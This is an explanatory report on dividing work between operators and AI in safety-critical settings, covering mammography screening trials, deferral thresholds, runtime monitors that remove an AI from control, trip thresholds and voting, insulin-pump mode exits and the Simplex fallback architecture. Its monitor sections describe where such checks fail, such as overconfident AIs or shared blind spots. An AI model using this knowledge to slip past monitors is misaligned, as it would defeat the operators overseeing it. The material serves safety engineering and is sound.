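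*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in reading workload in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. Radiologists also found more cancers with the AI (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it), with no significant increase in false alarms.

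Finding more cancers does not show that removing the second reader is safe, because some of the extra cancers may grow too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

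The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading as "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. They narrowly did, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is the best single estimate, but the trial did not establish that there was any reduction.

Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. Most of this gain came from finding more cancers at screening. For every 1,000 women, radiologists using the AI found 1.4 more cancers, while only 0.2 fewer appeared later, between screenings, as interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some perhaps never. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and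 fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers presented these counts as descriptive results, not as statistical tests.

The MASAI trial combined two of the working arrangements. The AI sorted the mammograms and also advised the radiologists before they decided, so the trial cannot show how much each function contributed. A hospital that bought only the sorting function could not count on the same results.

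Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study used a different arrangement. Radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result, which kept the human and AI readings independent until a group discussion. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any mammogram above a preset risk score went to that discussion, even if no radiologist had selected it. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In Korea's AI-STREAM study, where one radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 screened.

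*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into an average detection ratio of 1.13, but advises readers not to use it because the trials were designed to answer different questions. This advice matters more to a designer than the average does, because "AI-supported screening" can mean replacing a reader, assisting one or choosing how many readers to use. Evidence for one of these uses is weak evidence for the others.

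### When the AI should pass on a case

MASAI used a score to decide how many people would read an image. Deferral goes further: the AI decides some cases alone and hands a person the ones it is likely to get wrong. The designer has to choose how likely an error must be before a person takes the case.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong about a case, *q* the probability that the person would be wrong about it, *C* the cost of an error and *T* the cost of the person's time. Leaving the case with the AI has an expected cost of *p* × *C*. Passing it on costs *q* × *C* + *T*, because the person may also be wrong and takes time to decide. The AI should therefore defer when

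*p* × *C* > *q* × *C* + *T*, or equivalently *p* > *q* + *T* / *C*.

Suppose a missed cancer is assigned a loss of 100 units and a human reading a loss of 1, and the person errs in 2% of cases. Each deferred case then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 + 1 = 3. The AI's own expected loss reaches 3 when its error probability is 3%, so it should defer any case above that. Two of the three percentage points reflect human error, and the third reflects the person's time. If a missed cancer were assigned a loss of only 20 units, the threshold would rise to 7%, because a human reading would be harder to justify.

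The benefit depends on how much the AI's error rate varies from case to case. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 cases, the AI's error rate is 0.5% on the 900 easy cases and 10% on the 100 hard ones, while the person's is 2% on both.

| Who decides | Cost of 900 easy cases | Cost of 100 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Person decides everything | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
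| AI defers the hard cases | 450 | 300 | 750 |

Deferring to the person when the AI's chance of error reaches 3% costs about half as much as using the AI alone and about a quarter as much as using only the person. If the AI had the same 1.45% chance of error on every case, no case would reach the threshold, and the cost would be the same as using the AI alone.

### What breaks the rule

The rule requires an accurate value of *p* for each case. An AI's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is wrong, so that it errs in about 3 of every 100 cases to which it gives a 3% error probability. If the AI in the example is overconfident and gives the hard cases an error probability of 1%, it will defer none of them. It will make about ten errors on those cases, where the person would have made two, and the total cost will return to 1,450.

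Calibration on average is not enough either. Suppose the AI gives every case in a group an error probability of 2%. The true figure is 1% for nine-tenths of them and 11% for the remaining tenth, which come from a new X-ray machine. The average is exactly 2%, so a check of the whole group would show no problem, but the cases from the new machine should all go to a person. The reactor's AI could fail in the same way on a raw material with an unfamiliar impurity. Calibration tests therefore need to cover separately each site, machine and type of case with enough data.

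Korom and colleagues compared the Penda tool's colours, which are a rough guide to the chance of error, with the physicians' ratings. The colours worked fairly well for diagnosis, where the physicians found errors in 46% of visits that ended in red, 35% in yellow and 21% in green. For choosing laboratory tests and other investigations, the figures were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colours gave no useful information. Even where the ranking worked, many green visits contained errors, and physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits with a green result for treatment. Penda's clinicians saw every patient themselves, but a clinic that used green to skip human review would miss those errors.

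The other weak point is *q*, the person's error rate. Engineers usually measure it on an ordinary mix of cases, but deferral gives the person only the hard ones. In the batch of 1,000, an error rate of 2% means 20 errors. Suppose 15 of them fall among the 100 hard cases and 5 among the 900 easy ones. The person's error rate on hard cases is then 15%, worse than the AI's 10%. Deferring those cases now costs 1,600 instead of 300 and raises the total to 2,050, compared with 1,450 for the AI alone.

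A person who sees only hard cases may also become worse at judging them, because each takes more effort and there are no normal cases for comparison. Designers should therefore measure *q* on the deferred cases, under the workload the person will have. They could also mix in some easy cases. With the values above, adding 100 easy cases takes 100 units of time, which is worthwhile if it lowers the person's error rate on the 100 hard cases by more than one percentage point.

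The harm from delay can change too. If a fault causes the AI to defer 50 cases at once, the last person to receive an answer may wait hours, and *T* is no longer 1. The designer needs to limit the queue and plan for what happens when it fills up.

### When the pair does worse than its better member

A person and an AI working together can do worse than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

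People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that the person has to judge when to follow the AI, and someone who is worse at the task is often worse at that judgement too. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, which is most of what operators do. AI systems have improved considerably since 2023, so they probably now outperform people in more of these tasks.

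The finding does not show that designers should remove the person. An operator's employer may not be allowed to use the AI alone, and then the relevant comparison is with people alone. Most of the experiments measured average performance, which barely reflects the rare failures for which a reactor needs a person. Very few gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, as deferral does.

Hughes and Habli later raised doubts about applying findings from one kind of team to another, which is a further reason for caution about the average. In ScreenTrustCAD, the combination did slightly better than the AI alone. One radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist did not see the AI's answer first, so they could not simply defer to it or argue with it.

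Penda's red alerts are closer to the losing pattern, since clinicians often set aside advice that experts considered sound. But neither Penda study tested the AI alone, and the AI could not have examined the patients. To measure how often operators accept bad advice, as well as how often they reject good advice, researchers need experiments that deliberately give people wrong AI answers.

### Power grids, railways and air traffic

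Control rooms are harder than the medical cases in two ways, because each decision changes the next one and the time to decide may run out. *Toward a holistic framework for human-AI collaboration in safety-critical systems* (Bessa, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common design framework for power grids, railways and air traffic management. A companion article by many of the same researchers, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), describes the working arrangements.

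One proposed assistant for power grids recommends ways to relieve an overloaded line, such as rerouting the current or reducing a generator's output. The operator chooses, and the AI learns from the choice. A prototype screen shows the state of the grid, a timeline, the alerts and the recommendations. The operator can see each recommendation's expected effects before accepting it, although the AI still gives its answer first.

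Railway companies are exploring two arrangements for rescheduling trains after a disruption. In joint decision-making, the dispatcher and the AI can each propose a new schedule and check the other's. This lets a dispatcher work out a plan before seeing the AI's version, or reject the AI's plan for a reason that isn't in the AI's data. In the more automated arrangement, the AI detects the problem, chooses a schedule and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority.

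The railway can use this second arrangement because its signalling system is independent of the AI. Mussi and colleagues explain that a bad schedule therefore cannot create a safety-critical situation, though it could still delay many passengers. The signals do the same job as the reactor's protection system. A grid or air traffic AI would need comparable protection before its designers could use this arrangement.

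A proposed AI for air traffic control would divide the airspace into sectors, each handled by a controller or team. Supervisors currently decide when to split a busy sector or merge two quiet ones. With the least automation, they would examine the AI's recommendation, ask for an explanation and edit the recommendation if necessary. Under "management by consent", the AI would split or merge sectors once a supervisor approved. With full automation, it would do so without approval, and people could only revise the result afterwards.

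SESAR JU, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, plans a similar progression for controllers. They would first choose among options the automation presents, then review and improve its preferred solution, then decide which aircraft to leave to it, and finally supervise a system that runs by itself. In its roadmap, SESAR JU aims to reach the second stage by 2035 and the last by 2045, for certain phases of flight. The third stage reverses deferral, because the person decides which cases the machine gets. It depends on the controller knowing which aircraft the automation handles badly.

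Like Bainbridge, Mussi and colleagues warn that passive supervisors lose vigilance and skill. They suggest making the operator a "director" who gives instructions to one or more AI systems, which then divide up the detailed work. A grid operator might ask for a 20% load reduction in one region and leave the AI to find the switching operations. Mussi and colleagues argue that this keeps people engaged, but their article proposes research directions and includes no trial with operators. They also acknowledge that there is little evidence on how greater transparency affects response time, workload or situational awareness. Ali, Thinh and colleagues found in *Human-AI hybrids in safety-critical systems* that air traffic management still makes limited use of combined human-AI systems. The case for these arrangements therefore rests on general research about operators and automation, with no trial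 comparable to MASAI to support it.

Designers can immediately use one part of the proposal, the last time to decide, which Mussi and colleagues define as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect automatically at 14:20 and rerouting the current takes six minutes, the operator must decide by 14:14. An AI that delivers its recommendation at 14:10 leaves the operator four minutes to check it. If checking takes seven minutes, the operator can only accept the recommendation unchecked or miss the 14:14 cutoff.

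The designer must also decide what happens at 14:14 if the operator has not answered. If the AI needs consent, it does nothing and the line disconnects. If the operator has only a right to object, the AI reroutes the current, and a wrong choice may overload another line. The safer rule depends on the harm each outcome could do, and may differ between a quiet night and a storm. Operators need to know in advance which rule applies.

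## Setting the conditions that remove the AI from control

Designers divide work between an operator and an AI on the assumption that the AI will perform as they expect. They also set triggers that remove some or all of its authority when it doesn't. A monitor measures something about the AI, its inputs, the process or the operator, and the trigger compares the result with a threshold. Setting the threshold too sensitively causes false trips, which remove an AI that was performing acceptably, while setting it too laxly causes missed triggers, which leave a failing AI in control.

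### What a trigger can watch

The table gives one possible trigger for each type of signal for the reactor AI that is allowed to change the set-point between 178 and 185 °C without approval. The thresholds are invented.

| Signal | Trigger in the reactor plant | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The reactor is hotter than 187 °C | A bad set-point that has not yet changed the temperature |
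| Operating domain | The raw material contains more than 2% of an impurity | A condition that no instrument measures |
| Input unlike the training data | The flow, pressure and feed temperature form a combination far from any in the records | A wrong answer to a familiar-looking input |
| The AI's own uncertainty | The AI's estimated margin of error exceeds 4 °C | A confident error |
| Disagreement | A second model's set-point differs by more than 3 °C | An error that both models make |
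| Failed self-check | The AI produces nothing for 12 minutes | Software that runs normally and gives a wrong answer |
| Operator's state | The operator does not answer a prompt within 60 seconds | An operator who answers without following the process |

A physical limit needs only a sensor and a threshold, so engineers can verify it thoroughly, but it reacts late. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, check earlier by predicting a vehicle's path and testing whether it would break a safety rule, such as staying clear of obstacles. Their monitor keeps learning while it runs, which may conflict with EASA's proposal to bar safety-related systems from learning in service.

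An operating-domain monitor compares current conditions with a written list. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It checks, for example, that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and has rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side. The operating domain also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor could not check this because the image data had no weather records.

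A monitor needs a description of the training data to detect unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and pixel variety of each training image. The monitor rejects a new image if any of these four properties is extreme. Checking each property separately can miss an odd combination. In the reactor, the flow and the feed temperature might both be ordinary, yet never have occurred together. A measure such as the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how variables normally move together, could detect such a combination.

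An AI can also make errors on familiar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes gaps in the data from gaps in the model, using the example of a rare traffic sign. The training images may contain too few examples of the sign, or the model may never have learned it because developers tuned the training for the best overall score. A detector that only compares inputs with the training data may accept the sign as familiar.

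A disagreement between two models or sensors shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. With three, the two that agree can outvote a single faulty one. Agreement is weak evidence that models are right if they learned from the same records, because two models that have never encountered a particular impurity may both choose the same wrong temperature.

Self-checks test for faults in the software and its hardware. *RAISE* (2023), a safety framework for AI in radiology, recommends tracking running time, memory use, failures and the model's version, and notifying an administrator if the model fails or takes too long. The version matters because a threshold that suits one version may not suit the next.

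A monitor can judge the operator's state by tracking their gaze with a camera, measuring the time since their last action or prompting them to press a button. None of these methods shows whether the operator understands what the plant is doing. If the operator has fallen asleep, handing them control would leave nobody in charge, so the system should instead call a colleague, restrict the AI to cautious changes or start an automatic fallback.

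### Why the AI's confidence is a weak sole trigger

Many neural networks give a confidence score with each answer. Developers can also measure how much answers vary between several trained versions of a model, or between repeated runs of one model with random parts switched off. Another method, conformal prediction, uses the model's past errors to put a margin around each new answer, wide enough to contain the true value in, for example, 90% of cases. That rate holds only while new cases resemble the old ones.

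A confidence score comes from the same model and training data as the answer, so if the impurity is missing from the plant's records, the AI's confidence may stay high when it should fall. The runway network reported only detections with a confidence score of at least 0.695, but 13% of these were still wrong or misplaced the runway's outline.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how a neural network can give a confident answer for an image that looks valid, even though the features the network normally relies on are missing from its internal calculations. The paper proposes monitoring those features and discarding the answer if they are absent. It notes that EASA's guidance already asks for monitoring at this level, as well as of inputs and outputs, but that no established method exists for it.

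An AI's confidence in each step is also a poor guide to whether a long sequence of steps is safe. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, warn that a system can look competent at every step while small errors build up. They list intervention triggered by uncertainty among the field's immature techniques. An AI that raised the reactor's set-point by half a degree every ten minutes might be confident each time, so the plant should also limit the total change over a shift.

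### How well detectors predict errors

A detector of unfamiliar input is a useful trigger only if it fires more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Dario and colleagues tested this with 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The network made an error on 20% of them. Besides monitors of the operating domain and the input, they built one that records the range of values inside the network when its detections are correct and rejects any detection whose values fall outside that range.

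The paper reports rejections as shares of all the images. Dividing them by the numbers of wrong and correct results gives a clearer picture:

| Monitor | Share of errors rejected | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| Input unlike the training data | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three, where any one can reject | 48% | 39% |

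Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The input detector was barely better than chance, and only the monitor of the network's internal values clearly separated errors from correct results.

The researchers then degraded the images. In moderate artificial fog, the input detector rejected 76% of the errors and 79% of the correct results, so its alarms didn't help identify when the network was wrong. With the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 82% of images. The input detector rejected every image, which was reasonable, but the monitor inside the network rejected only 6% of the errors.

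The researchers chose a simple detector to illustrate the principle, though better ones exist. They used a small network and counted a detection as correct only if it closely matched the runway's true outline. Some of the test images lay outside the operating domain, where a designer would want a rejection even if the network was right. The monitors also judged each image separately, whereas a real landing provides a sequence. Dario and colleagues still conclude that such monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

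Lin and Dutta argued in 2025 that unfamiliar input need not lead to a safety violation. They tested their path-predicting monitor on a small-scale racing car among fixed obstacles and a race car among moving ones. They report that it caught a high share of collisions in good time, with a smaller loss of precision (the share of warnings that were correct). A vehicle's path is easier to predict than many industrial processes, so a plant would need its own test.

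### What DIN SPEC 91527 recommends

Germany's standards body published DIN SPEC 91527 in December 2025 to help developers, testers and auditors choose ways to monitor AI in operation (DIN, 2025). It is a consortium specification, which requires less consensus than a full national standard. It covers unintended loss of performance and leaves cyber security for later work.

The summary of *DIN SPEC 91527* (Weimer, Meyer-Vitali and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of decline in an AI's performance. A faulty update can damage the AI, or a sensor can wear out. Conditions can change, as with new lighting or a different patient population. The meaning of a category can also change, so that an answer that used to be right becomes wrong.

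The specification has an annex of 92 metrics and a three-stage procedure for using them. Developers first describe a metric, including its inputs and outputs, on a "Metric Card". They then prepare a "Monitoring Card" for the specific system, and finally evaluate the metric while the system runs. One of DIN's two worked examples uses root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, to monitor energy predictions. If the reactor's AI predicted 181, 183 and 180 °C and the temperature was 180 °C each time, the root mean squared error would be about 1.8 °C.

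This metric works in the reactor because the true temperature is available within minutes. Many others on the list, such as accuracy and recall, also need the correct answer, which a hospital may not have for months. A trigger that must act at once needs a metric that can be calculated without the correct answer, such as the Mahalanobis distance, also on the list.

In the specification, Weimer and colleagues leave the threshold to be set for each use. They give re-evaluation and maintenance as examples of what should happen when a system crosses it. Those responses suit a slow decline measured over many cases better than a reactor that is overheating now. A plant can take its metrics from the specification but has to work out the thresholds and immediate responses itself.

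### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the AI controls the reactor for 8,000 hours a year, and in 8 of those hours its control is truly unsafe. A monitor detects 95% of the unsafe hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. It then produces

- 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 true trips a year, and
- 0.01 × 7,992 ≈ 80 false trips a year.

Safe hours outnumber unsafe ones by 999 to 1, so fewer than one in eleven of the monitor's trips is justified, even though its error rates look low. An operator who investigates ten trips and finds nothing wrong may well dismiss the next one.

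Changing the threshold changes both error rates. The middle row below shows the monitor just described, and the other two rows give invented rates for the same monitor at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Unsafe hours detected | False alarms in safe hours | Unsafe hours missed per year | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 0.08 | 400 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 0.4 | 80 |
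| High | 80% | 0.1% | 1.6 | 8 |

Let *F* be the cost of a false trip and *M* the cost of a missed unsafe hour. The yearly cost is the number of false trips times *F* plus the number of missed hours times *M*. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 72 false trips and prevents 1.2 missed hours, which is worthwhile only if *M* is more than 60 times *F*. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 320 false trips and prevents 0.32 missed hours, which is worthwhile only if *M* is more than 1,000 times *F*. The middle threshold is therefore best when *M* is between 60 and 1,000 times *F*. The deferral rule for individual cases also weights errors by their costs.

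*F* should include the lost yield, the operator's time, the risk of the handover itself and the damage to trust. If a missed hour could kill someone, a designer may prefer not to put a price on it, and can instead set a maximum number of misses and choose the threshold that stays within that limit with the fewest false trips.

The error rates are uncertain. If a monitor caught all eight unsafe hours in a year, its true detection rate could still be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence, so engineers need simulated faults as well as operating records. False alarm rates measured on training data also tend to be too low. Dario and colleagues set the limits of their input detector at the extremes of the training images, with a cut-off such as 1% for each property. Such limits should flag only a few per cent of images like those in training. The detector flagged 19% of the test images, which showed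 other runways and included approaches outside the operating domain.

### Voting between monitors

The plant could add a second monitor with the same error rates. If the two are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, both raise a false alarm in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of safe hours. Both detect 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of unsafe hours. The result depends on the voting rule:

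| Rule | False trips per year | True trips per year | Unsafe hours missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Either of two can trip | 159 | 7.98 | 0.02 |
| Any two of three must agree | 2.4 | 7.94 | 0.06 |

Requiring two monitors to agree removes almost all false trips but doubles the missed hours. Letting either one trigger a trip removes almost all missed hours but doubles the false trips. With three monitors, requiring any two to agree gives fewer false trips and fewer misses than a single monitor, but it costs more and depends even more heavily on the monitors being independent of one another.

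Real monitors are rarely independent, because they share sensors, training data, power supplies and designers. Suppose a dirty sensor makes both monitors raise a false alarm in 0.2% of safe hours, and each raises unrelated false alarms in another 0.8%. Each monitor's false alarm rate is still about 1%, but requiring both to agree now leaves more than 16 false trips a year, instead of the 0.8 expected from independent monitors. Shared blind spots similarly increase misses. If neither monitor can detect the impurity responsible for 4% of unsafe hours, and each misses another 1% for its own reasons, a system that trips when either monitor raises an alarm misses about 0.32 unsafe hours a year. That is about one every three years, compared with one every fifty years for independent monitors.

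Tests on ordinary data may not reveal the problem. On ordinary runway images, the input detector and the monitor inside the network overlapped only slightly more than chance. With the heaviest noise, a rule requiring them to agree would have caught just 6% of the errors, because the internal monitor failed along with the network. The monitor depends on values that the network calculates from the same noisy image.

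Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitors different sensors and methods. In the reactor plant, one monitor could use the thermometer inside the vessel and another could calculate the heat of the reaction from the cooling water's flow rate and temperature rise. Engineers should then measure how often both are wrong at the same time, especially under bad conditions, and use that figure instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

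### Waiting before a trip and before a return

A noisy sensor's reading may cross a threshold for a second and then return to normal. Time persistence prevents a trip in such cases by requiring the signal to stay over the threshold for a set time or number of readings. If each reading in a safe period had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three given consecutive readings all being false alarms would be one in a million. The real improvement is usually smaller because a disturbance that affects one reading often affects the next.

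Requiring a condition to persist also delays every true trip. With readings ten seconds apart, waiting for the third takes 20 seconds. A reactor heating by 5 °C a minute gains 1.7 °C in that time. It would go from 190 °C to the protection system's limit of 200 °C in two minutes, so a three-minute wait would be useless. The wait must end while switching control can still help. Designers can also let an extreme reading trip the system immediately and apply the delay only to borderline readings.

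Returning control to the AI needs a separate threshold from removing it, an arrangement called hysteresis. Suppose the AI loses control when the impurity exceeds 2% and regains it when the level falls to 2% or below. Readings of 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8, 2.2, 1.7 and 1.4% would cause six transfers of control. If the AI instead regained control only below 1.5%, the same readings would cause two transfers, one at the first 2.1% and one at 1.4%.

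A wider gap between the thresholds for removing the AI and restoring it prevents more switching back and forth, but keeps a working AI out of service for longer. The gap should exceed the normal noise in the signal, which engineers can measure from the plant's records.

### Graded responses

A trigger need not remove all of the AI's authority at once. The reactor plant could use four responses:

| Response | Condition | Effect |
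|---|---|---|
| Warn | One unusual input reading | The AI keeps its authority, and the display shows the operator what is unusual |
| Restrict | Three unusual readings in a row, or two models more than 3 °C apart | The AI may lower the set-point but needs approval to raise it |
| Hand over | Impurity above 2%, or a failed self-check | The operator chooses the set-points, or an automatic fallback does if the operator does not respond |
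| Stop | Reactor at 200 °C | The protection system stops the reactor, whatever the AI's condition |

False trips are less disruptive when the response is mild. If a restriction is a tenth as disruptive as a handover, the designer can set a more sensitive threshold for it and catch more problems early. Each warning should still help operators decide what to do, so that they don't learn to dismiss it.

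The system must also be able to skip steps. If the cooling fails, going through a warning and a restriction first would waste time the operator needs. Doubt about the AI is seldom enough reason by itself to stop the reactor.

### What frequent exits did to insulin pump users

Diabetes care provides the best-documented example of people living with a machine that repeatedly hands back control. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. A hybrid closed-loop pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the background supply of insulin, while the user enters meals. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first on the market, used a conventional control algorithm rather than AI, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. Its sensor needed calibration two to four times a day. When the pump left its automatic mode (Auto Mode), the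 user had to manage the insulin supply again.

This happened often in the early systems. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, a study of children and adolescents, counted 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 by the third month. The average was 5.1 a week, more than three times the rate of the hypothetical reactor monitor, whose 80 false trips a year come to about 1.5 a week.

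In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 people using the 670G. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode after three months, and 33% after a year. Of the 26 who had stopped by then, 16 cited sensor problems as a reason.

Young people found it particularly hard to keep using Auto Mode. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports on 92 children and young adults whose time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months. By then 28 had stopped using it, and 21 of those had also given up the glucose sensor. Berget, who led that study, reported in a later conference abstract that 49% stopped within 12 months. An Australian study, *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, found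 a similar decline, from 78% of the time at four weeks to 63% at six months.

These users were giving up a system that helped control glucose. In the study that Healio describes, time in the recommended glucose range rose from 50.7% to 56.9%, and people who used Auto Mode more tended to have better long-term glucose levels. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, cites sensor errors, the work of calibration and excessive alarms as the main reasons for stopping. Alarms can also lead people to stop using a glucose sensor without automatic control. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, 7 of the 25 children who stopped did so because of too many alarms.

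The studies do not show how many exits were false trips. Leaving automatic control may be correct when the sensor is unreliable, but it still interrupts the user's day or sleep. Designers of other systems should therefore count all interruptions, including the justified ones.

Current pumps do much better. Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, analysed data from 4,120 users of the 670G's successor. The users spent 94.1% of the time in automatic control and left it 0.9 times a week, including 0.4 times a week when the system itself caused the exit. Several of the researchers worked for Medtronic, and the data came from people who uploaded their records. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* gives a similar figure, 90%, for more than 100,000 users. The 780G is also conventional automation, and its algorithm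 is of the same general type as its predecessor's, according to *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*.

A direct comparison called FLAIR suggests that who used the pumps only partly explains the difference. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the newer system gave adolescents and young adults fewer alerts and kept their glucose in range for longer, while they spent a similar amount of time at dangerously low levels on both systems.

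The newer system also uses a graded response. When a calibration is overdue or a sensor expires, the pump first switches to a temporary mode called "Safe Basal", and it leaves automatic control only if the problem lasts beyond the time limit. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, which reports the trial in adolescents and adults, lists these timeouts among the common reasons for an exit. Participants had 1.2 exits a week, about a quarter of them at night.

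## Building the automatic fallback

An automatic fallback needs a backup controller that can run the process once a trigger has removed the AI. Engineers have to verify the backup, make sure it takes over while it can still rescue the process, and prevent the AI from interfering with the transfer.

### The Simplex architecture

Many automatic fallbacks follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In a dissertation written under Sha, Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

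Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a short program checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. A command to a physical process is harder to check, because nobody can tell from the command alone whether opening a valve by 10% is right. A Simplex monitor therefore checks whether the process is in a state from which the backup could still return it to safety.

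The architecture has four parts, shown here for the reactor plant:

- The high-performance controller normally runs the process. In the plant, this is the AI that chooses set-points.
- The verified backup performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. In the plant, it is a fixed schedule of tested set-points.
- The monitor reads the state of the process at regular intervals and decides which of the two may be in control.
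- The switch passes on the set-point from the AI or the backup and ignores the other.

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which keeps an unverified controller safe with a monitor and a verified backup. The standards body ASTM International published a practice for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. The practice calls the unverified controller the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function". It adds an input manager, which checks the data the monitor relies on. An applicant can use the practice to show a regulator that these parts keep the aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds, but still has to work out the bounds for each aircraft.

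### The condition that makes it safe

At every moment, the backup must be able to keep the process within its limits if it takes over at the next check. Switching to the backup only when the process reaches a limit is too late, because no backup can cool a hot vessel instantly.

The states from which the backup can do this form the recoverable set. Let *x* be the state of the process, *L* the set of states within the limits, and *b*(*t*, *x*) the state that the process reaches *t* seconds after the backup takes over in state *x*. The recoverable set is then

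*R* = { *x* : *b*(*t*, *x*) is in *L* for every *t* ≥ 0 }.

The AI may stay in control only if every state it could cause before the next check lies in *R*. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately, while the process is still in *R*. A process that starts in *R* therefore stays within its limits, however poor the AI is, provided that the monitor, the backup and the engineers' model of the process are correct.

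The state includes more than the quantity that has a safety limit. For example, a vessel at 388 °C may be recoverable if it is heating slowly but not if it is heating fast. Engineers can rarely calculate the full set of recoverable states, so they look for a smaller region that they can prove lies inside it. Yang, Islam and colleagues do this with barrier certificates, which are mathematical proofs of safety. Using a smaller region is safe, but it makes the backup take over earlier than necessary.

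### Calculating the switching point

Suppose a furnace must stay at or below 400 °C, and its temperature can rise by 2 °C a second. The monitor checks it every 0.5 seconds. The backup needs 3 seconds to act, after which the temperature still overshoots by 4 °C. The sensor may be wrong by 1 °C. The switch has to leave room for all of these:

- 0.5 seconds until the next check, at 2 °C a second: 1 °C
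- 3 seconds until the backup acts, at 2 °C a second: 6 °C
- overshoot: 4 °C
- sensor error: 1 °C

The sensor error, the delays and the overshoot add up to 12 °C, so the backup must take over at a reading of 388 °C or below. In the worst case, the sensor shows just under 388 °C when the true temperature is almost 389 °C, so the monitor leaves the AI in control. Half a second later, the furnace is at 390 °C and the monitor switches to the backup. The temperature climbs to 396 °C before the backup acts, then overshoots to 400 °C.

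In general, if *r* is the rate of rise, *c* the time between checks, *d* the backup's delay, *o* the overshoot and *e* the sensor error, the highest safe switching point is

limit − *r* × (*c* + *d*) − *o* − *e*.

The assumed rate of rise counts for the whole 3.5 seconds, so an error in it matters a great deal:

| True rate of rise | Highest temperature if the switch is at 388 °C | Switching point needed |
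|---|---|---|
| 1 °C a second | 396.5 °C | 391.5 °C |
| 2 °C a second | 400 °C | 388 °C |
| 3 °C a second | 403.5 °C | 384.5 °C |
| 4 °C a second | 407 °C | 381 °C |

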